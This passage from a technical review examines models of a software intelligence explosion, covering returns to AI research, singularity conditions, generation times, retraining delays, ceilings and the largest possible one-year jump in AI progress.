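One reply to Greenblatt argues that full automation might not speed up progress at all. Current language models learn deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version, so thinking quickly between versions might not help much with research that requires learning something new at every step. Greenblatt answered that such systems would have automated perhaps 98% of AI research, not all of it. Davidson and Houlden's definition supports that answer, because a copy that learns much more slowly than a human researcher is not equally capable. On this view, slow learning would delay full automation but give little reason to expect a small speed-up once it arrives.

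Greenblatt's other main reason for expecting faster progress is that additional compute would become more valuable. Before full automation, new chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. Afterwards, they can also run more AI researchers. In another reply in the same discussion, compute keeps growing at its old rate and r is two-thirds. A 1% gain in software then provides enough extra labour for another two-thirds of a per cent, which leads to another four-ninths, and so on, for a total of 3%. The loop therefore triples the effect of any growth in inputs.

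The reply also assumes that AI labour grows twice as fast as before, even without better software, because new chips allow both more copies and better models. With labour and compute equally important, total input grows 1.5 times as fast as before. Software therefore improves 4.5 times as fast, and AI progress overall is almost three times as fast. If r is one-half, software improves 3 times as fast and overall progress is twice as fast. But chip supplies may grow more slowly by then, and these multiples would then apply to a lower starting pace.

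### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that the model was "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and the commenter found no justification for the value of λ. A forty-page paper with a growth model and random simulations could lead readers to think its forecast has stronger evidence than it does.

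The commenter's main example was the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They also list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do. For example, better data could give a 3- to 300-fold gain, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm could give a 3- to 30-fold gain. Multiplying all the gains on the list gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which they reduce to between 4 and 10 because some gains may overlap. The commenter asked why the gain from better algorithms couldn't be 300-fold or three-million-fold, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict it.

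Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it considers each input from several angles. Each input's effect on the results is easy to trace, and anyone who disagrees with a value can change it. Davidson agreed that the figures for the ceiling were especially uncertain. They were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and the range should probably have been wider, which would make very large explosions more likely. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts and added warnings about guesswork.

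Davidson disputed the claim that the paper contains no evidence about the size of an explosion. The data on r leave a real chance that progress would slow down from the start. Ten years of AI progress would also require about ten orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, more than many technologies have ever achieved.

The reply is stronger for the three-year result than for the ten-year one. The three-year result depends little on the ceiling, and it barely changed when Davidson reran the simulation with the upper end of the ceiling's range six orders of magnitude higher. It depends much more on the initial speed-up, for which the evidence is also thin. If the true speed-up is 4 instead of 8, making three years of progress in one year requires an r of about 1.2 even without a ceiling, so the result would depend on superlinear returns.

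More careful modelling of the same evidence would not solve this problem. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. The trials proposed earlier, in which companies vary the labour and compute that research teams get, would also help measure the initial speed-up.

### A constant speed-up

Moving from slow to fast growth requires the growth rate to rise for a while, even if it later stays constant. Ord describes such a path in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed, until AI approaches the ceiling.

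In Ord's simplest example, which leaves out the transition, AI capabilities would follow some path A(t) if people did all the research, and AI makes everything happen ten times as fast. The new path is A(10t), which is the old curve with its time axis compressed. If each doubling on the old path takes 5% longer than the last, the same is true on the new path, but each doubling takes a tenth as long as before.

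If AI progress as a whole sped up tenfold, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress. Ord expects that to create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if the curve's basic shape didn't change. Past progress came partly from growing compute, so if compute stayed fixed, software would have to improve about 20 times as fast as before to produce the tenfold speed-up. That is within Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial software speed-up, though only about one in six of their draws is that high.

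## Infinite slopes and singularities

A growth model can have an infinite slope in the curve of software against research effort, at some amount of effort, or in the curve of software against time, at some date. The first kind can occur even when the feedback loop slows down from the start, so it does not by itself show that there will be an explosion.

### An infinite slope at zero effort

Suppose the software level is the square root of cumulative effort, which is the a = 0.5 curve from earlier. The curve's slope at effort x is 1/(2√x), which is 5 when x is 0.01 and 50 when x is 0.0001. The slope is infinite when x is zero, so the first research looks infinitely productive.

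Now let the software do the research, with no duplicated work. The effort added per unit of time equals the software level, so cumulative effort R follows

dR/dt = √R

Dividing both sides by √R and integrating from zero gives 2√R = t, so R = t²/4. The software level is √R, or t/2, which is the straight line given earlier for a = 0.5. The slope is infinite only at zero effort, and effort is above zero as soon as research begins.

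The one effect of the infinite slope is to let research start from nothing. If software were proportional to effort, starting with zero effort would mean no software, so there would never be any AI researchers or further effort. With the square root, R can stay at zero for any length of time and then start to grow. This doesn't matter in practice, because people will have done decades of AI research before AI takes over the work.

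The same pattern holds for other exponents. The curve x^a has an infinite slope at zero whenever a is between 0 and 1, and these are exactly the cases in which returns diminish and the loop slows down. If a is above 1, the slope at zero is zero and the loop speeds up. With a = 1.5 and R starting at 1, for example, R = 1/(1 − t/2)², which reaches infinity at t = 2. With the square-root curve and the same starting point, the software level has only doubled by then.

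### The condition for a singularity

A singularity does require an infinite slope over time. A curve can pass every finite level before a certain date only if it gets steeper without limit as the date approaches. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives a general condition for this, which does not assume a power law. Let the speed of progress be any function of the software level:

dA/dt = f(A)

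At level A, climbing a small further distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

The curve reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite on every date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f must also stay above zero, because growth would stop at the level where f reached zero.

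With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. These times sum to 1, so there is a singularity at t = 1. With f(A) = A, every doubling takes 0.69 units, so infinitely many doublings take infinite time. For power laws in general, the total time is finite exactly when the exponent is above 1, which corresponds to r above 1.

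The condition depends on how f behaves as A grows without limit. Any finite improvement takes a finite time, so the shape of f over that range cannot decide whether the whole integral is finite. Software might follow f(A) = A² until it was a trillion times better and f(A) = A from then on, so that it accelerated enormously but never reached a singularity. It could also grow exponentially for the first trillion-fold improvement and only then begin the kind of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

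Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited range without strong assumptions about the shape of f. Every estimate of r for AI software has this limitation. These estimates can indicate whether progress would accelerate just after full automation, but they are weak evidence about a singularity because it depends on software levels that no one has observed.

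### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If λ and β are constant, acceleration always ends in a singularity. The simplest function that gives acceleration without a singularity is f(A) = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate is log A, which rises forever. The table compares this case with two others, all starting from a level of 2.

| Doubling | Time if f(A) = A | Time if f(A) = A log A | Time if f(A) = A (log A)² |
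|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 2nd | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 3rd | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 10th | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.013 |
| 100th | 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.00014 |
| All doublings | infinite | infinite | 1.44 |

In the middle case, doubling times shrink towards zero, but not fast enough for their sum to be finite. The nth doubling takes log((n + 1)/n), which is close to 1/n, and the first n doublings take log(n + 1). A hundred doublings take 4.6 units of time and ten thousand take 9.2. The software level at time t is 2^(e^t), a double exponential that is finite at every t. After ten units of time, the level has more than 6,600 digits.

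A power law cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, because its exponent is constant. The exponent is the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when the software level rises by 1%. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, it stays above 1 by the same margin, which is enough to produce a singularity. For A log A, the corresponding percentage is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.14 when A is a thousand, 1.07 when A is a million and 1.04 when A is a trillion. Davidson's r is therefore above 1 at every level but approaches 1 as A rises. Anyone who fitted a power law to a stretch of this curve would find an exponent above 1 and wrongly predict a singularity.

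Infinitely many such functions lie between exponential growth and a singularity. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, and further logarithms give faster growth still, but none of these curves reaches infinity in finite time. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity.

This zone is narrow, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. But he suggests how AI research might enter it. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. The pace of research is then proportional to A log A. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil earlier preferred this form for a similar reason. Kurzweil also thought the historical data already showed double exponential growth, and he found it hard to explain how a finite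 world could produce infinite knowledge.

The roboticist Hans Moravec explored the same boundary much earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's knowledge and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, which produces a singularity. Moravec thought the assumption about speed was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but a singularity still occurs if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge. He could not solve the cases between these two.

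Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that if x grows at a rate of x(1 + log x), it grows double exponentially without a singularity. Squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity. By adding more layers of logarithms, Moravec got closer to the threshold for a singularity without crossing it.

Robin Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) quotes an early objection to the 1999 equations from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The Jones law already includes both effects but still allows a singularity when r is above 1.

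### Progress in rounds

Differential equations treat every improvement as immediately helping with the next, but AI development goes in rounds. An AI system helps to find improvements, a company builds them into a new system, and the new system starts work. The generation time is the length of one round. Ord compares the process to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

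Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to the software level. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if

- the generation times have a finite sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … < ∞, and
- the gains have an infinite sum, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … = ∞.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, the level stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many rounds. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and together they take the software past every finite level.

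Larger gains per generation cannot produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and the fourth generation, which ends at time 2.08, raises it to a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

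A fixed minimum generation time rules out a singularity. If each round takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite level. This holds even for growth laws that pass the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A², the differential equation reaches infinity by a fixed date because it compounds infinitely often in a finite time, but adding A² once per round of fixed length produces only double exponential growth.

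This test has to use generation times rather than doubling times. If a system improves more in each round, its doubling time can shrink to zero while every round still takes a month. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training runs and later reinforcement learning.

The idea of a shrinking generation time goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's description of the model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985), AI systems take over the research behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the systems then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

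Moravec later found that infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time even if speed rises less than exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation takes two years, and the nth works n² times as fast as the first. All the generations together then take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the first hundred take about ten years, the first thousand take about fifteen, and the total grows without limit. The threshold for a finite total lies just above n log n log(log n) and so on, the same chain of logarithms that appears in the continuous case.

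Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and developing better methods for the main training run takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Ord expects the gains from repeated redesign to run out unless the underlying model also changes.

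### How retraining changes the picture

The clearest candidate for a minimum generation time is the training of a new model, which has taken about three months for leading systems. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion, not prevent it, because developers can use some efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable.

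Suppose each training run takes a fixed fraction k of the time the last one took. All the runs together then take 1/(1 − k) times as long as the first. If the first run lasts two months, infinitely many runs take 20 months with k = 0.9 and 8 months with k = 0.75. This assumption is the same as Ord's condition on generation times. Eth and Davidson point out that r must also stay above 1 after the company has used part of its gains to shorten training runs, and they concede that it might not be possible to shorten the runs and keep r above 1 at the same time.

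The calculation also requires the runs to keep getting shorter forever. With k = 0.75, the 20th run would take about six hours and the 50th about four seconds. Each run would need time to load data, move results between chips and check that the new system worked, and that time may not shrink as fast as the amount of computation.

Even a short minimum run time would rule out the singularity but still allow very fast progress. If runs could never take less than a day, the sequence with k = 0.75 would reach that minimum in just under eight months. The company could then complete 365 runs a year. If each run made the software only 10% better, a year of runs would improve it by a factor of about 10^15, unless the software reached a ceiling first.

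In the Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining might delay acceleration. Davidson's rough median is that software must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Retraining requires the extra doubling described earlier, which raises the total to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. For example, if one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

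Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that starts at full automation, with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
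| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are much longer than 20% because the spreadsheet model assumes that companies have not shortened their training runs much by the time of full automation. If automation arrives gradually, runs will probably get shorter along the way, and the smaller estimate is more realistic. Davidson also expects better scaffolding and more efficient ways of running models, which the spreadsheet leaves out, to reduce the delay.

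The infinities in the table do not show that a singularity could occur despite retraining, because no part of the loop in the spreadsheet has a minimum length. According to Ord's theorem, such a minimum would prevent a singularity. In the spreadsheet, the company uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to continuously train one model, which becomes more productive as the training accumulates. The spreadsheet's results are more useful as estimates of delay.

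Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Ord's paper by early December 2026. One possible objection is that AI companies do not work in neat rounds. They can add new tools and fine-tune existing models while the next large training run is still going, so progress may be closer to continuous than the theorem assumes. But Ord also considers a smooth version, in which the speed of progress depends on the software level a fixed time T earlier:

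dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If T is three months, the pace of progress during the next three months depends only on levels that software has already reached. Those levels are finite, so the pace is finite too, and the same is true of every later three-month period. The delay therefore prevents the singularity, whether or not progress comes in jumps. The objection would succeed only if the delay before improvements take effect could keep shrinking towards zero.

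Defenders of the continuous models could also reply that they don't treat the infinity as a prediction. Eth and Davidson say that they treat some variables as growing continuously when they would really grow in small steps. Ord agrees that a model with a singularity can be accurate over a large range of software levels before it breaks down. On this view, the theorem is less a refutation of those models than a reason to expect them to fail in one particular way, with acceleration weakening once rounds cannot get much shorter.

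### A fast curve and a slow singularity

The theorem makes it easy to construct a very fast curve that has no singularity and a very slow curve that has one. For the fast curve, suppose the software level starts at 10 and each two-month round squares it. The level rises to 100, then to 10,000, 10^8, 10^16 and 10^32, and after a year it is 10^64. Software doubles about every 18 days during the first round and about every 14 hours during the sixth. But the generation time is still two months, so this curve never becomes infinite.

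The slow curve is another of Ord's examples. The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to the level. All the rounds together take 100.6 years, and their total gain has no limit, so the curve has a singularity at 100.6 years. If this curve also starts at 10, it needs 12,367 rounds, or about 9.6 years, to reach 20.

| Years | Squared every two months | Gains of 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
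| 1 | 10^64 | 11 |
| 10 | a number with about 10^18 digits | 20 |
| 50 | a number with about 10^90 digits | 79 |
| 100 | a number with about 10^180 digits | 526 |
| 100.6 | finite | infinite |

Like any curve with a singularity, the slow curve makes unlimited progress just before the end, in this case in its last seven months. But a ceiling at 500 would stop it before those seven months, and it would never have risen by more than about a fifth in any one year. Its rounds also become impossibly short long before the singularity. After 64 years, when the level has gained 100, each round takes around 10^−36 seconds, far less time than light needs to cross a proton.

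A tiny difference in generation times decides which of these categories a curve belongs to. If the slow curve's rounds took 1/n years instead of 1/n^1.01, there would be no singularity, but the time to add the first 10 would rise only from 9.6 years to 10. Nobody could measure real generation times precisely enough to tell the two curves apart over that decade.

### Singularities that come from the measure

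Some quantities can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 10% of its tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Error rate | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | infinite |

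The last column follows dA/dt = A²/100, which satisfies the blow-up condition. But in month 10 the system only stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Perfect reliability may be hard to achieve, but it would not be paradoxical, and other systems could still do harder tasks or use less compute.

Ord, who uses the similar example of the average time between failures, borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that a change of coordinates can remove and those it can't. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the choice of coordinates. The one at the black hole's centre remains whatever coordinates are used.

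METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate returns to capability, has a similar weakness. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete tasks like those in METR's collection, however long they were, but it could still lack abilities that those tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from very few examples. Ord also doubts that longer time horizons would drive a feedback loop towards a singularity, because a system that can work for longer does not necessarily work faster.

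Changing the scale doesn't always remove a singularity. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. In Moravec's first model, computer speed V is proportional to 1/s, where s is the time left until the singularity, and knowledge W is the logarithm of V. If V is scaled to be 1 a year before the singularity, W is 0 then. One second before the singularity, V is about 32 million and W is only 17, but both become infinite at the same moment.

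Whether growth is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it much more than whether it reaches a singularity does. A level that squares every two months grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows exponentially, doubling every two months, and the logarithm of its logarithm grows linearly. People debating whether AI progress is accelerating therefore need to agree on a unit, but they can often debate whether it reaches a singularity without one.

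In Davidson's unit of software, an infinite value would mean that a fixed stock of chips did an unlimited amount of research in a finite time, so it can't be the harmless kind of infinity. If a model predicts this by a certain date, one of its assumptions must fail before then, such as that r is constant or that rounds can keep getting shorter.

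## The largest jump in a short window

Anyone preparing for fast AI progress needs to know how much of it could fit into a few months or a year. The date of a singularity is little help, because it depends on software levels that nobody may ever reach. A more useful number is the largest jump, the greatest proportional rise in the software level within any window of a chosen length. For a window of length D, it is the greatest value, over all starting times t, of

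log A(t + D) − log A(t)

Base-10 logarithms give the jump in orders of magnitude. If software improves 1,000-fold in its best year, its largest one-year jump is 3 orders of magnitude.

The growth rate is the slope of log A, so the jump in log A over a window equals the area under the growth-rate curve in that window. A very high growth rate therefore adds little if it is brief enough. For example, growth at 100 orders of magnitude a year for one hour improves software by less than 3%.

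Software progress can start infinitely fast and still produce only a small jump. Suppose that t years after full automation, software has improved by √t orders of magnitude. The growth rate is infinite at t = 0, but software improves by only one order of magnitude in the first year. Software that improves at a steady 4 orders of magnitude a year makes a larger jump over any window longer than 23 days.

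Yearly jumps can also grow without limit on a curve that has no singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes an example in which the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month, so the level follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The level grows by 3.1 orders of magnitude in the first year, 9.4 in the second and 15.6 in the third, but it is finite on every date.

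### Where the best window lies

Moving a window slightly later adds some growth at its end and removes some at its start. The jump within the window gets larger if the growth rate is higher at the end than at the start, and smaller if it is lower. Where the largest jump falls therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

- If growth slows from full automation onwards, the best window starts at full automation.
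- If growth speeds up until software hits a ceiling, the best window is the last one before the ceiling.
- If growth speeds up and then slows down, the best window has the same growth rate at both ends. A window too long for that starts at full automation, as long as growth at its end is still faster than it was before automation.

### A worked example

Suppose software used to improve by half an order of magnitude a year, the initial speed-up is 8, and researchers don't duplicate any work (λ = 1). Just after full automation, software improves at a rate of 4 orders of magnitude a year. Growing compute used to contribute as much to AI progress as software did, so each order of magnitude again counts as one year of AI progress at the old pace.

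If r is 0.7, software improves about 42-fold in the first year, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. More than half of those 1.6 orders come in the first four months. By the end of the year, growth has slowed from 4 orders of magnitude a year to 0.8, which is still faster than before automation.

If r is 1, the growth rate stays the same and every one-year window contains 4 orders.

If r is 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after 0.65 years, or just under eight months. There is then no largest one-year jump, because the number of orders of magnitude gained has no limit. The jump is finite only if software has a ceiling. Suppose r stays at 1.2 until software reaches the ceiling and then stops improving. Software reaches a ceiling 4 orders above its starting level after 6.1 months, and a ceiling 12 orders above it after 7.7 months. Both climbs fit into one year, so the largest one-year jump equals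 the full distance from the starting level to the ceiling.

| Case | Largest one-year jump (orders of magnitude) | Largest four-month jump | Best four-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | The first |
| r = 1 | 4 | 1.3 | Any |
| r = 1.2, ceiling at 4 orders | 4 | 3.2 | The last before the ceiling |
| r = 1.2, ceiling at 12 orders | 12 | 10.3 | The last before the ceiling |

The table includes only progress made after full automation. A one-year window that started a few months earlier and ended at the ceiling would add about 0.2 orders of magnitude to the last two rows.

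If the ceiling is only 4 orders of magnitude away, acceleration doesn't change the one-year jump, because steady growth would also reach the ceiling in exactly a year. It does change the four-month jump, so people would have much less time to respond if growth accelerated.

It is hard to say what such jumps would mean in practice. Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute, a jump of 6 on the scale used here, might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses this estimate as a reference point.

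### When returns fall before the ceiling

An abrupt ceiling makes the arithmetic easy, but returns would probably get worse on the way up. The worked example can include the rule from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in which r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. Let x be the natural logarithm of the software level, X its value at the ceiling and r₀ the starting value of r. With λ = 1, the growth rate becomes

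growth rate = k × e^x × (1 − x/X)^(X/r₀)

where k is again the growth rate just after full automation. The next table gives the largest one-year jump when r starts at 1.2.

| Distance to the ceiling | r stays at 1.2 until the ceiling | r falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 orders | 4 | 2.5 |
| 12 orders | 12 | 4.6 |

With the distant ceiling, the gradual fall in r removes most of the jump. The growth rate peaks at 6 orders of magnitude a year, when r reaches 1 after 2 orders of progress. It returns to its starting value before software has covered a third of the distance to the ceiling. The jump is 4.6 orders, only slightly more than the 4 orders that a constant r of 1 would give without any acceleration.

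The growth rate in this case rises and then falls, so the best four-month window is the one with the same rate at both ends, about 5.4 orders of magnitude a year. That window starts about two and a half months after full automation and contains 1.9 orders of magnitude of growth, compared with 1.7 in the first four months.

Ord suggests a different way for growth to run out, modelled on populations that outgrow their food supply. A term that slows growth starts out tiny and becomes large only near the ceiling. In the simplest version, growth is exponential at first and its rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is the software level and K is the ceiling. Software still grows at 99% of its full rate at a hundredth of the ceiling, and at 90% at a tenth. Almost all of the slowdown happens within the last order of magnitude, so the result is close to that of an abrupt ceiling.

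Nobody knows which pattern AI software would follow. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their rule is very specific and could be wrong in either direction. They expect an early decline because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. They had already cut their median r from 1.7 to 1.2 for the same reason, to allow for progress between 2025 and 2030.

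### Ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden give an 18% chance of ten years of AI progress in a single year. Their two conditions are that the ceiling is more than ten orders of magnitude away and that r stays favourable until software is close to it. A very large initial speed-up could partly replace the second condition, because at r = 1 a speed-up of 20 would be enough. It could not replace the first, because the distance to the ceiling limits how much progress can happen in any period.

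In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Finnveden changed the simulation's assumptions one at a time to see how each affected this result.

| Version of the simulation | Chance of ten years of progress in one |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | about 60% |
| r starts at 3.6, the top of its range | about 60% |
| r stays constant until the ceiling | 33% |
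| Main version, with r falling from the start | 18% |

Without a ceiling, the chance of getting ten years of progress within the year is roughly the probability that r is above 1. Software reaches infinity within the year in most runs with r above 1, so ten years of progress is about as likely as a hundred. With r at 3.6, acceleration is so strong that only the ceiling can prevent the jump, so the chance is roughly the probability that the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 36%, close to the 33% in the third row.

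The remaining drop to 18% comes from the gradual fall in r. Finnveden's rough explanation is that both conditions must then be met with some margin. If that means a ceiling at least 11 years away and a starting r above about 1.5, each condition holds in half of the draws or somewhat fewer, and both hold in about a fifth. The initial speed-up changes the chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points, less than it does for the three-year result.

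Davidson agreed with this analysis but thought that even 18% might be too high. If r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away, the simulation keeps r above 1 for the first 11 orders, but Davidson sees a good chance that it would fall below 1 after only a few. One reason is that research labour would grow far faster than compute, so a shortage of experiments could set in partway through. A high r at full automation is therefore weak evidence for a jump of ten orders.

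The ceiling could also be further away than Davidson and Houlden assumed. When Davidson raised the upper end of the ceiling's range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

Past efficiency gains are a poor guide to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden note that the best-documented gain in training efficiency, for models at the level of GPT-2, is about two orders of magnitude in three years. But Finnveden pointed out that this measures how little compute a company needs to reproduce an old capability, while the ceiling depends on how much more capability it can get from the same compute. There may be far more room for the second kind of gain, because the first is limited by the minimum compute needed to train a useful model.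 Davidson accepted that this weakens the argument for a low ceiling. Finnveden also cited the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas AI at full automation would already match human researchers.

Continued growth in compute would increase the largest six-month jump more than the largest one-year jump. Davidson roughly estimates that it might bring ten years of progress in six months instead of a year. But progress slows quickly once r has fallen below 1, so the full year might still contain only about eleven years of progress.

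Other forecasts fall on both sides of these figures. Davidson and Houlden convert the median scenario in *AI 2027* to about six years of progress in eight months, and their simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of something faster. But Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, the largest jump would be small even if r started well above 1.

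### Rounds that stop getting shorter

A minimum generation time also limits the largest jump, even if the software level has no ceiling. In the path that Ord considers plausible, the growth rate climbs while the rounds of improvement get shorter, plateaus once they cannot get shorter, and later falls. If the plateau lasts at least a year, every one-year window inside it ties for the largest one-year jump.

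The size of that jump depends on how many rounds fit into the window and how much each one improves the software. Suppose every round makes software 20% better. If each round takes at least a month, the largest one-year jump is 0.95 orders of magnitude. With a minimum of a week it is 4.1, and with a minimum of a day it would be 29, far more than Davidson and Houlden think possible. None of the three curves has a singularity, so ruling out a singularity leaves almost the whole range of outcomes open.

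If each round instead adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear once the rounds stop getting shorter. The proportional growth rate then falls, and the window with the largest jump includes the moment when the rounds reach their minimum length.

Ord also warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence. It could stop at the limits of neural networks or silicon chips. It could run out of training data on subjects that people rarely write about, or the system could become too large and complicated to keep improving. Two explosions that started from different AI systems might therefore end at different levels. Davidson and Houlden estimated their ceiling by comparison with the human brain, and it may be well beyond what any particular design can reach.

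### Growth spurts

Most of the curves so far treat software as a single quantity, but AI will probably help with some parts of it much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this unevenness could make progress accelerate for a while and then stall.

In one example, an AI system runs two processes, and its total compute is the sum of what each uses. AI research improves only one of them. Suppose that process uses 90% of the compute. Making it 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total to about a tenth, so the whole system becomes 9.9 times as efficient. Further gains in that process add little, because the other process now uses nearly all the compute. Even a singularity in the improvable process would make the whole system only about 10 times as efficient.

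A spurt can also end because the component itself has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels currently achieve 50% of the possible efficiency, they can improve by a factor of two at most, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. New model designs are harder to check, so they may become the bottleneck. The spurt could resume if AI then learned to speed up that work as well.

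Fixed compute might stop a spurt too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme model in which AI capabilities equal min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If A starts at a hundredth of T, capabilities can rise 100-fold and then stop. But researchers could keep inventing algorithms that need more compute than anyone has, and if they had enough of these ready, doubling the compute would immediately quadruple capabilities. The largest jump might then come when a new data centre opened, long after full automation.

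### What a measurement of returns can show

The value of r at full automation does not by itself determine how large the jump would be. In the worked example, an r of 1.2 at that point is compatible with one-year jumps of 2.5, 4, 4.6 and 12 orders of magnitude, depending on the ceiling and on how r falls.

The measurement would still be a good guide to the near future. After three months, all four curves that start with r = 1.2 have risen by 1.1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.7 if r is 0.7. The four curves separate later, at software levels that nobody had observed when the measurement was made.

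Repeated measurements would help more. After the first order of magnitude, which takes about two and a half months in all four cases, r is still 1.2 if the ceiling is abrupt. If r is falling steadily, it is 1.1 with the distant ceiling and 0.9 with the near one. Ord recommends tracking how r changes, along with how quickly and how far companies can shorten their generation times. He considers a value above the threshold only limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below it only limited evidence against one.

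Measurement error is a serious obstacle to forecasting the largest one-year jump. The chess estimate of r, for example, has a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.1, but with an abrupt ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away, raising r from 1 to 1.05 increases the jump from 4 orders to 8.8. No existing method could detect that difference in r. With a ceiling 4 orders away, the same change would not affect the jump, so the precision forecasters need depends on how far away the ceiling is, which they don't know.

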